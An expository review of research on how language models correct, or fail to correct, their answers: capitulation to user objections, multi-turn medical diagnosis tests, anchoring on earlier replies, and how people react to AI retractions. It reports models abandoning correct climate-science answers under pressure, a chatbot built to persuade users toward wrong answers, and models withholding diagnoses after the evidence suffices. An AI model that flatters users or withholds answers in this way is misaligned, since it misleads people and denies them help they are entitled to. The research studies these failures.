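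"Are you sure?" is therefore a safer question for a user to ask than "Shouldn't it be 36?", because it doesn't suggest a wrong answer for the model to agree with. But what the reply tells the user depends on the model. If GPT-4o repeats its answer, the user has learned little, since it repeats most of its wrong answers too. If DeepSeek's model changes its answer to an easy problem, the first answer was probably right.

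### Which of the early findings still hold

The stronger models in this study lost far fewer right answers than the 2023 models did. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions had halved after one review, whereas GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost no more than 2% of their right answers to the solvable problems. The questions and prompts differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Tsui's results suggest that models improved partly because developers now train them on text full of corrections.

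Without new information, a model still misses most of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected at most a quarter of its wrong answers to the solvable problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 found little more than a quarter of the errors in Song's test. It also remains sensible for developers to compare self-checking with a vote among independent answers, since both use extra computing and a vote doesn't depend on the model judging its own work.

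The more recent benchmark *UXBench Pro* (October 2026) had assistants write new responses where an earlier one had failed, and an automated judge rated 42.9% of the new responses satisfactory. The figure was 54.8% for factual errors and 53.1% for misunderstandings of what the user wanted, but only about 33% for answers that were too long or badly formatted. Stronger models did better on every type of failure. This is encouraging, but the benchmark covers only cases where the earlier response had failed, so it doesn't show whether stronger models are also better at leaving good answers alone.

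### When the user is wrong

Capitulation means giving up a right answer because the user objected, even though the user offered no new evidence. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a test of it at the COP31 climate conference. The researchers challenged correct answers that 15 models had given to questions about climate science. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts, and finally cited evidence they had made up. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model gave up some right answers. When challenged, some denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of global warming.

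About 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. This figure covers only the answers that changed, so it doesn't mean that models give in 80% of the time. If a model abandoned 50 out of 500 right answers, for example, about 40 of them would have changed at the first objection, and the model would still have kept 90% of its right answers. The figure suggests that most of the changes come from ordinary disagreement, the kind an assistant will meet most often, and fewer from fake credentials or invented studies.

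The overall finding also doesn't show how the models differ. The UNESCO report gives no separate results for the 15 models, according to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026). Illingworth ran a similar test with three false climate claims, three kinds of pressure and three assistants, for a total of 27 conversations. None of the assistants changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini called the claims false throughout. The free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those five Illingworth had claimed to be a climate scientist. Nine conversations per assistant are too few to rank them, and ceasing to call a claim false is less serious than endorsing it. But the results show that assistants don't always give in at once.

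The UNESCO test has the opposite limitation to Tsui's. The researchers challenged only right answers, so a model that never changes its answers would get the best possible score. GPT-4o kept most of its wrong answers in the repair study, and the same tendency would probably help it do well on such a test. Training a model to do well on this test alone could produce an assistant that won't correct its mistakes, which would be a serious fault if it gives quick answers and relies on correcting them later.

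A good test challenges both right and wrong first answers in the same words, such as "I think that's wrong", so that the model can't tell from the challenge whether its answer was right. A model could get a perfect score by always giving in if testers challenged only wrong answers, or by always refusing to change its answer if they challenged only right ones. When the test includes both, a model can do well only by reworking the question to check its answer.

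Real objections carry some information, because users don't object at random. Suppose an assistant gets 90 answers in 100 right, and users object to five of the ten wrong answers and five of the 90 right ones. Half of all objections would follow a wrong answer, even though only one answer in ten is wrong. Ignoring objections would therefore waste useful evidence, but always giving in would spoil one right answer for every wrong one corrected. The better policy is to attempt the question again after an objection, with more thinking than the first time, and to change the answer only if the new attempt gives a different one.

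### Which objections help

Outside experiments, users respond to a bad answer in many ways. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis with its own software and gave the researchers only grouped results. A language model labelled each conversation for "friction", or anything that slowed the user's progress, and classed the friction as productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning.

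Friction appeared in 49.7% of the conversations. In 42% of those, the problem had more than one source, typically a vague request that the model then misread. The model alone was the source in 38.6%, mostly because it could not do what the user wanted. False statements by the model were the main source in 8.3%, which is about 4% of all conversations. Errors that neither the user nor the labelling model noticed would not appear as friction, so this figure is not Claude's error rate.

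Users tried to solve the problem themselves in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Most often, they corrected the misunderstanding directly or supplied what was missing, and 61.8% of these cases ended productively. The rate was slightly higher when users asked a clarifying question (67.1%). Among more specific responses, challenging the model's reasoning had the highest rate of productive endings (81.5%), followed by asking for something simpler (80.3%) and correcting a factual error (76.8%).

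Rephrasing the request worked less well. It ended unproductively in 19.8% of cases, and in 40.4% when the user had removed an image and tried again. This is probably because new wording often gives the model no information about what went wrong, whereas a challenge to its reasoning points to the step it should recheck. Someone told to walk to the car wash would probably get a better answer by asking how the car will get there than by asking the original question again.

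These percentages don't prove that the way users object causes the better outcome. People who can challenge a model's reasoning probably know more about the subject, and their conversations might have gone well whatever they wrote. The labels also depend on how a conversation appeared to go. If a user "corrects" a right answer and Claude accepts the correction, the conversation may continue smoothly, and the labelling model could count it as productive. Shao and colleagues had no known solutions to compare the answers with, so their study, unlike the repair study, can't distinguish fixing a mistake from giving in to a mistaken user.

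The accuracy of the labels is also uncertain. For each type of label, the researchers compared the language model's choices with their own on ten conversations. The model agreed with them in 56% of cases at first, and they rewrote its instructions until it agreed in every case. But because they used the same ten conversations to guide the rewriting, the final agreement doesn't show how well the labels work on a quarter of a million others. Differences of a few points, such as that between asking questions and correcting directly, may therefore mean little, but the gap between challenging the reasoning and rewording the request is harder to dismiss.

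An assistant that relies on users to object will miss many errors, because most people don't write again after a first answer. Those who do may be least able to object when an error would do the most harm. Shao and colleagues sorted conversations by how much harm a mistake could do and how hard it would be to undo. In the highest group, which included legal contracts and major financial decisions, 52% of users substantially reworked what Claude gave them and 21% mainly asked for explanations, compared with 60% and 11% in the second-highest group. People who need a contract explained to them are poorly placed to notice that a clause is wrong, so for questions like these the assistant has to start the check itself.

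## Medical diagnosis with evidence arriving turn by turn

When someone asks an assistant about a symptom, more thinking may not help at first, because the assistant lacks facts about the patient. The user may mention tiredness in one message, a medication in the next and a blood test later. The assistant can name a likely illness at once and revise that diagnosis as the facts come in, or it can wait to answer until it has enough information. Either way, new evidence gives it a better chance of correcting itself than a model has when it only rereads its own answer.

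Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, compared the two approaches with a test called MINT. They took 1,035 cases from five collections of medical questions, most of them written for exams, and had a language model split each case into pieces such as symptoms, medications and laboratory results. A typical case became nine messages. To check that the splitting had lost nothing important, they rejoined the pieces in a single message. On average, accuracy was less than 1% lower than with the original text.

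### One case with the question first and last

The instructions for splitting up cases include a short example about a 66-year-old man who feels tired. He has high blood pressure, drinks three beers a day, and has a temperature of 37.1°C and a pulse of 78. The question is which diagnosis is most likely.

When the question comes first, the model receives it and the possible answers before any information about the man. Later messages give his age and sex, his tiredness, his blood pressure, his drinking, and finally his temperature and pulse. After each message, the model can wait, answer, or change an earlier answer, and its instructions are to wait if it doesn't have enough information. When the question comes last, the same five pieces of information arrive in the same order, but the model must wait for the question in the final message.

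A model that names an illness as soon as it reads about the tiredness gives the user a diagnosis before the other three pieces of evidence have arrived. Fang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a wrong answer on the third turn, repeated it on the fourth and corrected it on the fifth. If the question had come last, the user would not have seen the wrong answers, but would also have had no answer until the end.

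Fang and colleagues report that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns, a figure they give alongside results for GPT-5-mini on cases split into 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns. The 11 models in the study differed widely. Med42-v2-70B, a medical model, answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and options, with no facts about the patient. GPT-5-mini did this in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%. In nine-turn cases, GPT-5-mini first answered after 3.7 turns on average and Claude after 6.5. The instruction to wait therefore had some effect on the stronger models and almost none on Med42.

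### Wrong for a while or wrong at the end

When an assistant answers early, it can give the user a wrong answer that later evidence corrects, or it can make its own final answer worse. Both effects appear in the results on MedQA, which has 600 cases and is the largest of the five collections.

| Model | First answer right | Last answer right | Right when asked last | Never answered, question first |
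|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 21.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.1% | 76.4% | 75.6% | 50.3% |

Answering early barely lowered GPT-5-mini's final accuracy. But in one case out of five, the user would have received a wrong diagnosis that the model later corrected. By this report's measures, its repair rate was about 85% and its damage rate about 2%.

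Med42 corrected only about 56% of its wrong first answers and changed about 11% of its right ones to wrong ones. Its final score was almost 11 points lower than when the question came last, and it was 2 to 7 points lower on the other four collections. The break-even formula for quick answers assumed that an assistant that answers first ends up just as accurate as one that waits. That seems to be nearly true of GPT-5-mini but not of Med42, so a developer would also have to count the lasting loss of accuracy against answering early.

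Fang and colleagues report that the commercial models changed wrong answers to right ones up to 10.6 times as often as they changed right answers to wrong ones. Some of their detailed results show higher ratios, such as 11.8 for GPT-5-mini on MedQA. A model with a high ratio can still be unreliable, because a model that starts with many wrong answers has more to correct. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, changed 16.0% of its MedQA answers from right to wrong and only 9.6% from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell as it received more information about the patient.

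Abstentions distort the comparison for the models that tended to wait. The percentages of right answers evidently exclude cases the model never answered, since MedGemma could not otherwise have scored 76.4% with half the cases unanswered. Claude appears to do slightly better with the question first, but if unanswered cases count as failures, it solved about 73% with the question first and 89% with it last. For MedGemma the figures are about 38% and 75%. GPT-5-mini and Med42 answered nearly every case, so their results hardly change. Whether no answer is as bad as a wrong diagnosis depends on what the patient does next, but a patient who has supplied every fact and still gets no answer has gained little from the assistant's caution.

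### Laboratory results as a lure

Some kinds of evidence, such as laboratory results, make a model more likely to answer at once. Fang and colleagues took the 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results, spread them over ten turns and moved the results to turn 2, 5 or 10. When the results came on turn 2, GPT-5-mini answered immediately in 75.0% of cases, although it had been instructed to wait if it needed more information. The figure was 13.9% when they came on turn 5 and 8.3% when they came on turn 10. Part of this difference may arise because the model had often answered before the later results arrived. The percentages match 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36, so they may be based on far fewer than 249 cases.

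Early test results led to immediate answers more often for diseases that doctors diagnose largely from laboratory tests, such as hormonal disorders and infections. Given early results, GPT-5-mini answered at once in 88.0% of these cases, compared with 45.5% for other diseases. This is somewhat reasonable, because a blood test, unlike the patient's age, can settle such a case.

The early answers were no less accurate overall. GPT-5-mini's first answer was right in 76.8% of cases when the laboratory results came early, 77.6% when they came in the middle and 77.1% when they came last. Fang and colleagues recommend saving laboratory results for later turns, which they say can prevent a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3%. But that figure matches the gap in accuracy between Claude's first answers when the question came first (69.1%) and when it came last (92.4%), with the laboratory results last in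 both cases. It therefore measures the effect of the question's timing. The experiment shows that laboratory results prompt earlier answers, but it gives little reason to withhold the results.

When the results came early, most corrections came one turn after the wrong answer (77.8% for the diseases that depend on laboratory tests). One turn may take a minute in a chat, but if the next piece of evidence is a scan, the wrong answer could go uncorrected for a week.

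### Thinking more and waiting less

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, found that reasoning models answer before they have enough evidence, even though they have time to notice what is missing. The researchers cut 1,050 published case reports into about 26 pieces each and gave the models ten possible diagnoses per case. Three other models had marked the turn at which the evidence first ruled out every diagnosis but one, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. At each turn a model could wait or answer, but an answer ended the case, so the model could not correct a mistake.

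The table shows three of the seven models that they ran with and without thinking. Accuracy covers only the cases that a model answered.

| Model | Answered too early, no thinking | Answered too early, thinking | Accuracy, no thinking | Accuracy, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

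With thinking on, all seven models answered too early in at least 94% of cases. Feng and colleagues don't establish why. Training may have taught these models to solve each problem as given, since most practice problems include all the necessary facts. A developer who turns on reasoning to make an assistant more careful may get one that reasons at length about the first two symptoms and still answers too early.

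Models can also wait too long. Claude Opus 4.8 never gave an answer in 59.8% of cases, although each case eventually contained enough evidence. When Feng and colleagues shuffled only the evidence that came before the marked turn, between 29.0% and 52.9% of outcomes changed. In some of these cases, a model answered when the evidence came in one order but never answered when it came in the other.

### How an early answer binds later ones

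Suppose a user asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, so the assistant answers three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay therefore gains only 12 an hour, and the right answer becomes five hours. A model should find this easily if it starts afresh, but it may instead try to patch the "three hours" it has already written.

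*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on this problem and hundreds of others in programming, mathematics and writing. A simulated user revealed each problem one piece at a time. On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received the whole problem at once. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others at avoiding this drop.

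On the programming and mathematics problems, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so the gap is not a clean measure of the harm from answering early. The simulation also stopped at the first correct answer, so a correct first attempt could count as late just because the conversation ended there.

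Tests in which the user repeated everything at the end give better evidence. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on four of the tasks when it received all the pieces as a list in a new conversation, but 76.6% when it received the same list as the last message of the old conversation. Since the list was the same, the 14-point gap must come from the conversation before it. Even correct programs carried traces of earlier attempts and were 27% longer than those written in a single turn.

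Failures in a multi-turn conversation could come from either the user's scattered messages or the model's own earlier replies. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to a gap between what users mean and what models understand. This may explain some failures on vague requests, but it hardly explains those in MINT, where a model that answered early had already seen the exact question and the possible answers.

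In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify an object or moment in a video, giving the clues one per turn while the video stayed available. To isolate the effect of the model's own earlier answers, they replaced them with a wrong answer or the right one, or deleted them, before the model gave its last answer. The table gives accuracy for four of the six models, averaged over five tasks with 3,218 questions in total.

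| Model | Own replies kept | Wrong answer planted | Right answer planted | Replies deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6% | 15.7% | 92.7% | 50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4% | 23.2% | 70.7% | 52.5% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4% | 5.9% | 90.5% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2% | 46.0% | 59.1% | 53.8% |

A planted wrong answer lowered accuracy in all six models, by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and by as much as 28.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The models had every clue and the whole video, so they could have rejected the planted answer. The software planted the same wrong answer at every turn, whereas a model's own replies are sometimes right, so the experiment exaggerates the problem in one way. Deleting the models' own replies tests their effect more fairly, and it raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 points.

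The models also relied less on the video after they had answered a few times. Suresh and colleagues greyed out the frames that contained the evidence and compared the drop in score with the drop from greying out the same number of other frames. When the clues came in one message, greying out the evidence lowered the score by 15.0 points more. When they came over several turns, the difference was only 5.7 points, which suggests that the models were relying on what they had already written. Deleting the earlier replies brought the difference back up to 13.7 points.

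Repeating a wrong answer seems to make a model less likely to drop it. After giving a wrong answer once, models dropped it on the next turn 61.5% of the time. After giving wrong answers on four or more turns in a row, they did so 23.5% of the time. Hard questions account for some of this decline, since a model is more likely to fail repeatedly on a question it can't solve. Still, a model that has repeated an error several times is unlikely to correct itself in the same conversation.

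Stronger models were less likely to repeat an answer after a new clue ruled it out. Qwen3-VL-4B did so 65.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.7% of the time. This fits the difference between Med42 and GPT-5-mini in MINT, though MINT by itself can't show that Med42's early answers caused its lower final score. Putting the question first also changes how a model processes the evidence. GPT-OSS-20B's final MedQA score was nearly three points higher when the question came first.

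### Starting again without the old answer

Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the assistant to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. Their results support this, since GPT-4o did nearly as well when a new conversation began with a list of the problem's pieces as when it began with the original problem. Repeating all the earlier facts at every turn helped much less, raising GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 65.3%.

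Software could do the same for the user by hiding the model's earlier replies from it before each new answer. When Suresh and colleagues did this throughout a conversation, final accuracy rose by 6 to 12 points in small tests. Telling a model to ignore its earlier answers didn't work, and Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.7%. Because the user has still seen the old answer, the software has to save it and compare it with the new one. If they differ, the assistant has to retract the old answer so that the user isn't left with two diagnoses and no explanation.

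An assistant can also say something useful early without naming an answer. In a test with 150 questions, Suresh and colleagues planted either a wrong answer or a false description of the video that ended with a promise to wait before answering. GPT-4.1 scored 44.0% after the wrong answer and 55.3% after the false description, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 19.3% and 50.7%. A third model had a smaller gap that could be due to chance. These results give a medical assistant a reason to begin with "how long have you had the fever?" rather than "this is probably flu". The test didn't include an answer marked as provisional, so it doesn't show whether such a label would make the model more likely to correct itself.

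To prevent premature answers, Feng and colleagues first blocked every answer before the turn at which the evidence became sufficient. Accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points on the cases that a model had originally answered too early. In real use, that turn isn't known in advance, so the result shows how much accuracy could improve with better timing but doesn't provide a way to achieve it.

Their practical version makes the model justify each diagnosis before the user sees it. The model proposes a diagnosis using a library of findings that distinguish similar diseases, compiled from other case reports. A second call to the same model then reviews the proposal and must quote the findings that favor it over the alternatives. Ordinary code checks that each quotation appears word for word in the patient's record. If the proposal fails the review or the quotation check, the assistant waits for more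 evidence.

This raised accuracy by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points in five models, with unanswered cases counted as wrong. Kimi-K2.6 went from 60.2% to 78.0%, and its share of premature answers fell from 49.6% to 20.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, from 34.2% to 85.3%, but mainly because it answered cases it had previously left unanswered. Its share of premature answers barely changed. In a test on 200 cases, removing the library lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, more than the 3.5 to 9.0 points lost by removing the review. Much of the benefit therefore came from extra medical knowledge.

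Starting again from scratch throws away what the model understood correctly along with what it got wrong. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to remove only the faulty part. Suppose a user wants a flight no earlier than 6 p.m. and the assistant records this as "before 6 p.m." It proposes an afternoon flight, and the user rejects it. The method then gives each recorded requirement i a score,

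c(i) = Σ b(x) × [1 − ℓ(i, x)].

Here b(x) is the probability that flight x is the one the user wants, given the rejection, and ℓ(i, x) is 1 if requirement i allows that flight and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the total probability of the flights that the requirement rules out. If evening flights have a combined probability of 0.7, the mistaken requirement scores 0.7. The assistant deletes a requirement with a high score, asks the user about one with a medium score and keeps the rest. Across four subject areas, none of them medical, this method cut the average number of exchanges needed to recover by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative. But it starts only when the user rejects a proposal, and a patient usually can't tell that a diagnosis is wrong.

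Training may eventually make such repairs less necessary. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to a problem revealed in pieces as if they had received it all at once. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

### From exam cases to patients

MINT's cases are much tidier than real consultations. An exam writer chooses facts that lead to one answer, and the model picks from a list that contains it. Real patients leave things out, mention irrelevant details and may have two illnesses or none. Feng and colleagues used reports of actual patients, but journals tend to publish unusual cases, and the models in that study also chose from a list. Holding the question until the end is also unrealistic, since people usually start a conversation with their question. An assistant can come closest to this design by collecting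 the facts before it answers.

Both medical tests also fix the order of the evidence, so the model's answers don't affect which fact comes next. In a consultation, an early diagnosis influences what the doctor asks next. *CLIMB* (2026), which tests models by having them question simulated patients with more than one condition, suggests that this makes early answers more harmful. At the start, the evidence favored the condition suggested by the patient's first complaint over an equally serious second one by 8 points. By the time the model stopped asking questions, the lead was 16 points, though this figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2 to 29. The lead grew because the model's questions followed its first idea, and in 46% of consultations it never considered the second condition. MINT could not have detected this effect.

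No patients took part in these experiments, so the results can't show who would have acted on an early diagnosis or what harm that would have done. MINT counts every wrong first answer equally, even though some could do more harm than others. Mistaking indigestion for a heart attack may lead to an unnecessary night in hospital, but a patient whose heart attack is first taken for indigestion may stay at home, and a correction two turns later may come too late.

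## How people respond when an assistant takes back an answer

A correction that arrives in time works only if it changes the user's mind, and it may also change how much the user trusts the assistant's next answer. Most researchers have measured only one of these effects. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) measured both by having a chatbot make a mistake, which either the chatbot or another source then corrected.

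### When a chatbot corrects its own mistake

Sen and Lee recruited 120 people online, and each talked for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot. Drew began with small talk about topics such as the person's day and favorite food, then stated a health myth as fact, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The participants rated how strongly they believed the statement, chatted with Drew a little longer and then received a correction from Drew, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry or a web page. Besides withdrawing the claim, the chatbots asked people for their reasons, answered with evidence and invited them to reconsider.

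All the ratings in the table use scales from 1 to 7.

| Source of the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Belief in the myth fell about equally in all three groups, but people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself. The estimated gap was about 0.8 points, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 1.4, and the reported tests cover only about 102 of the 120 people. The participants' comments fit the ratings. Several who heard the correction from Drew took it as a sign of honesty. One person who heard it from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been friendly only to cover up a lie.

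Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. The experiment doesn't establish that, because people rated Drew's trustworthiness only after the correction. In every group, Drew made a mistake that was then corrected. The score of 5.59 could therefore be lower than Drew would have received before the error, and some participants said they trusted it less than before. The results support the narrower claim that people trust a chatbot more after a mistake if it corrects itself than if another source corrects it.

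Part of the gap may also reflect people thinking well of whichever chatbot had just explained the facts to them, rather than giving it credit for admitting a mistake. They rated Dr. Kerry 5.29 for trustworthiness and 5.59 for expertise, close to Drew's scores when it corrected itself.

Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues that did include error-free agents. People found agents that corrected their own errors more humanlike and more capable than agents that had made none. This suggests that an assistant can correct an error without losing any trust. It is also a reason to be cautious about such ratings, since an agent that makes mistakes isn't more capable than one that doesn't.

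Drew made one mistake in one conversation, and Sen and Lee didn't observe whether people relied on Drew afterwards. An assistant that answers first and checks later would correct itself repeatedly, and people would have to decide each time whether to act on its next answer.

### Why a withdrawn claim keeps its influence

People may give a claim a lower belief rating and still use it. In the continued influence effect, people keep reasoning from information they know has been withdrawn. The best-known demonstration uses a story about a warehouse fire, which the psychologists Johnson and Seifert gave to American students in 1994. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, closely replicated the experiment with 44 French speakers.

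Everyone read 15 short messages about the fire, which may have started with a short circuit in a closet. About half of the readers read in the sixth message that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. In the thirteenth, they read a police investigator's statement that the closet had actually been empty. The other readers read in the sixth message that the closet was empty, and never read about paint or gas.

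The readers then divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions, such as where the explosions had probably happened. One answer to each question fitted the paint and gas. Readers who had seen the false report gave these answers an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, compared with 15.8 from the other readers. An even split would have given them 15. Both groups remembered the story about equally well.

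The effect was less than half as large as in 1994, and with only 44 people, the true effect could be anything from very small to very large. Laurent and colleagues also had no group that read the false report without the correction, so their experiment can't show how much the correction helped.

One explanation of the effect is that the false claim and its correction compete in memory. A question about explosions brings the gas cylinders to mind automatically, and the reader then has to make an effort to recall that there weren't any. The effect occurs even when people remember the retraction well, according to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), so forgetting the correction doesn't fully explain it.

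Another explanation is that the retraction leaves a gap in the story. If the closet was empty, the reader no longer knows why there were explosions. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, explain that people may prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct one with a gap. They cite experiments in which giving people a new cause, such as arson, eliminated the effect by filling the gap.

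An assistant can leave the same kind of gap. Suppose it blames a user's headaches on a new medication and later takes this back. If it offers no other cause, the user still has headaches to explain and may stop taking the tablets anyway. If it can point to a likelier cause, such as poor sleep, the user has less reason to go back to the first explanation. If the assistant doesn't know the real cause, it should say so rather than invent one.

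The effect doesn't occur with every kind of claim. In three experiments, Mickelberg and colleagues gave people 27 statements about a man called John, including a report of bad behavior that a later statement withdrew. In one version, the report said John had an affair with his best friend's wife. The withdrawn report still harmed people's impression of John in one experiment, but in the other two they discounted it completely. The gap explanation may account for this, since people can form an impression of John without the affair more easily than they can explain a fire without a cause. But the researchers had also included a statement that fitted the bad behavior, such as a visit to a marriage therapist, which should have made the report harder to discard.

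In the 2010 study, a detailed advance warning about the continued influence effect reduced people's reliance on outdated information but didn't eliminate it. A general reminder that people don't always check facts before spreading them helped less. A label such as "this answer may change" is closer to the general reminder, particularly if it appears on every quick answer, so it's unlikely to make later corrections fully effective.

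### A retraction carries less weight than new evidence

Readers of the warehouse story may have had good reasons to doubt the police investigator, in which case some of the continued influence was not a mistake. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, in *Retractions*, avoided this problem by using a guessing game in which every retraction is true and its correct effect can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

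A computer places five balls in a box. One is the "truth ball", which is equally likely to be blue or yellow. The other four are "noise balls", two blue and two yellow. The player estimates how likely the truth ball is to be each color. The computer draws a ball, shows the player its color and puts it back. After two draws, it either draws again or picks an earlier draw at random and reveals whether that was the truth ball or a noise ball. If it was a noise ball, the player has received a retraction.

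Suppose the first two draws are blue. Three of the five balls are blue if the truth ball is blue, and two are if it is yellow. Each blue draw therefore multiplies the odds of a blue truth ball by 3/2, and two of them raise the chance from 50% to 9/13, or about 69%. If the player then learns that one of these draws was a noise ball, that draw no longer counts and the chance falls to 60%. If the computer draws a yellow ball instead, the chance also falls to 60%, because the yellow draw cancels one of the blue ones. The retraction and the yellow draw should therefore change the player's estimate equally.

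Retractions had about half the effect of new draws. A new draw moved players' estimates by 7.4 percentage points on average, and a retraction moved them 3.7 points less than an equivalent draw. These figures come from the main version of the game, which 366 people played. Gonçalves and colleagues recruited 1,212 people across all versions and found the same pattern in each. In one version, players gave an estimate only at the end of each round, so reluctance to change an earlier estimate can't fully explain the weak response to retractions.

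Gonçalves and colleagues think retractions are harder to reason about. A yellow draw is evidence about the truth ball by itself, but a player who learns that a draw was noise has to combine that news with the draw's color and work out what to believe without it. Players took about 6% longer over retractions, and their estimates were less accurate.

The game leaves out everything that makes a real correction persuasive or annoying, so the figure of one half won't carry over directly to conversations with an assistant. But it suggests that people told "my last answer was wrong" will change their minds less than they should, even if they believe the statement completely. An assistant can make the reasoning easier by adding direct evidence for the right answer. For the car wash question, it could point out that the car has to be there, which is a reason to drive whether or not the user remembers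 the earlier advice.

Players also responded more fully when the retraction concerned the latest draw, probably because they could go back to their previous estimate. This is a reason to correct an answer promptly, before the user has combined it with other information. Players reacted less to new draws after a retraction, so if an assistant withdraws an answer and supplies the right one later, the replacement may have less effect too.

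### Following an assistant after seeing it fail

If a correction exposes an assistant as unreliable, users should rely on it less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how much less they rely on it. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for answers the researchers had chosen.

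In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, for the wrong answer every time or, in some experiments, for each half the time. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer. Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how many participants adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's position before the fifth conversation | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
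|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people didn't measurably adjust to the assistant's record, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback they did adjust, but 61% of unsure participants still accepted the answer of an assistant they had just seen fail four times. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of unsure participants would have switched to that answer by chance, so the assistant's arguments seem to have persuaded roughly another 20 in every 100.

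The participants knew that the assistant was unreliable. The instructions had warned everyone that it might not always be correct. When asked whether they would follow its advice in a real situation, those who had seen it fail every time gave it 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the assistant that had always been right. Ratings like those in the Drew experiment may therefore differ from what people do when an assistant gives them a fluent argument on a question they can't settle themselves.

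People also trusted the assistant from the start. In the first conversations of the last experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisors persuaded 50%. A good record mostly preserved this trust, and a bad one reduced it.

The assistant in these experiments had instructions to be as persuasive as possible. It sometimes conceded the point during a conversation, but the researchers gave the feedback on its errors, so the results don't show how people would respond if the assistant withdrew its own wrong answers. They still show why it should, because users who never learn about an assistant's errors can't adjust how much they rely on it. A developer who silently replaced wrong answers might keep users' trust, but would also keep them relying on the assistant more than they should.

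The experiments also suggest that if an assistant checked its work and wrongly changed a right answer, people would often accept the change. On questions where participants were unsure, the assistant was no better at arguing for true answers than for false ones. Without feedback, it talked more than a third of participants out of right answers they had held with about 95% confidence.

### Apologies, promises and improvement

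*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots can recover from failures, reviews experiments in which apologies, explanations and promises did less to restore people's belief in a robot's ability and integrity as its errors accumulated. Trust fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. An assistant that writes "I won't make that mistake again" usually can't guarantee it, because the same model may repeat the mistake in the next conversation.

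Actual improvement seems to restore trust better than apologies or promises do. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied trust repair when people and an AI system have different strengths. According to Sen and Lee's summary, an update that showed the system had improved raised trust above its initial level. By contrast, Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore trust after repeated failures.

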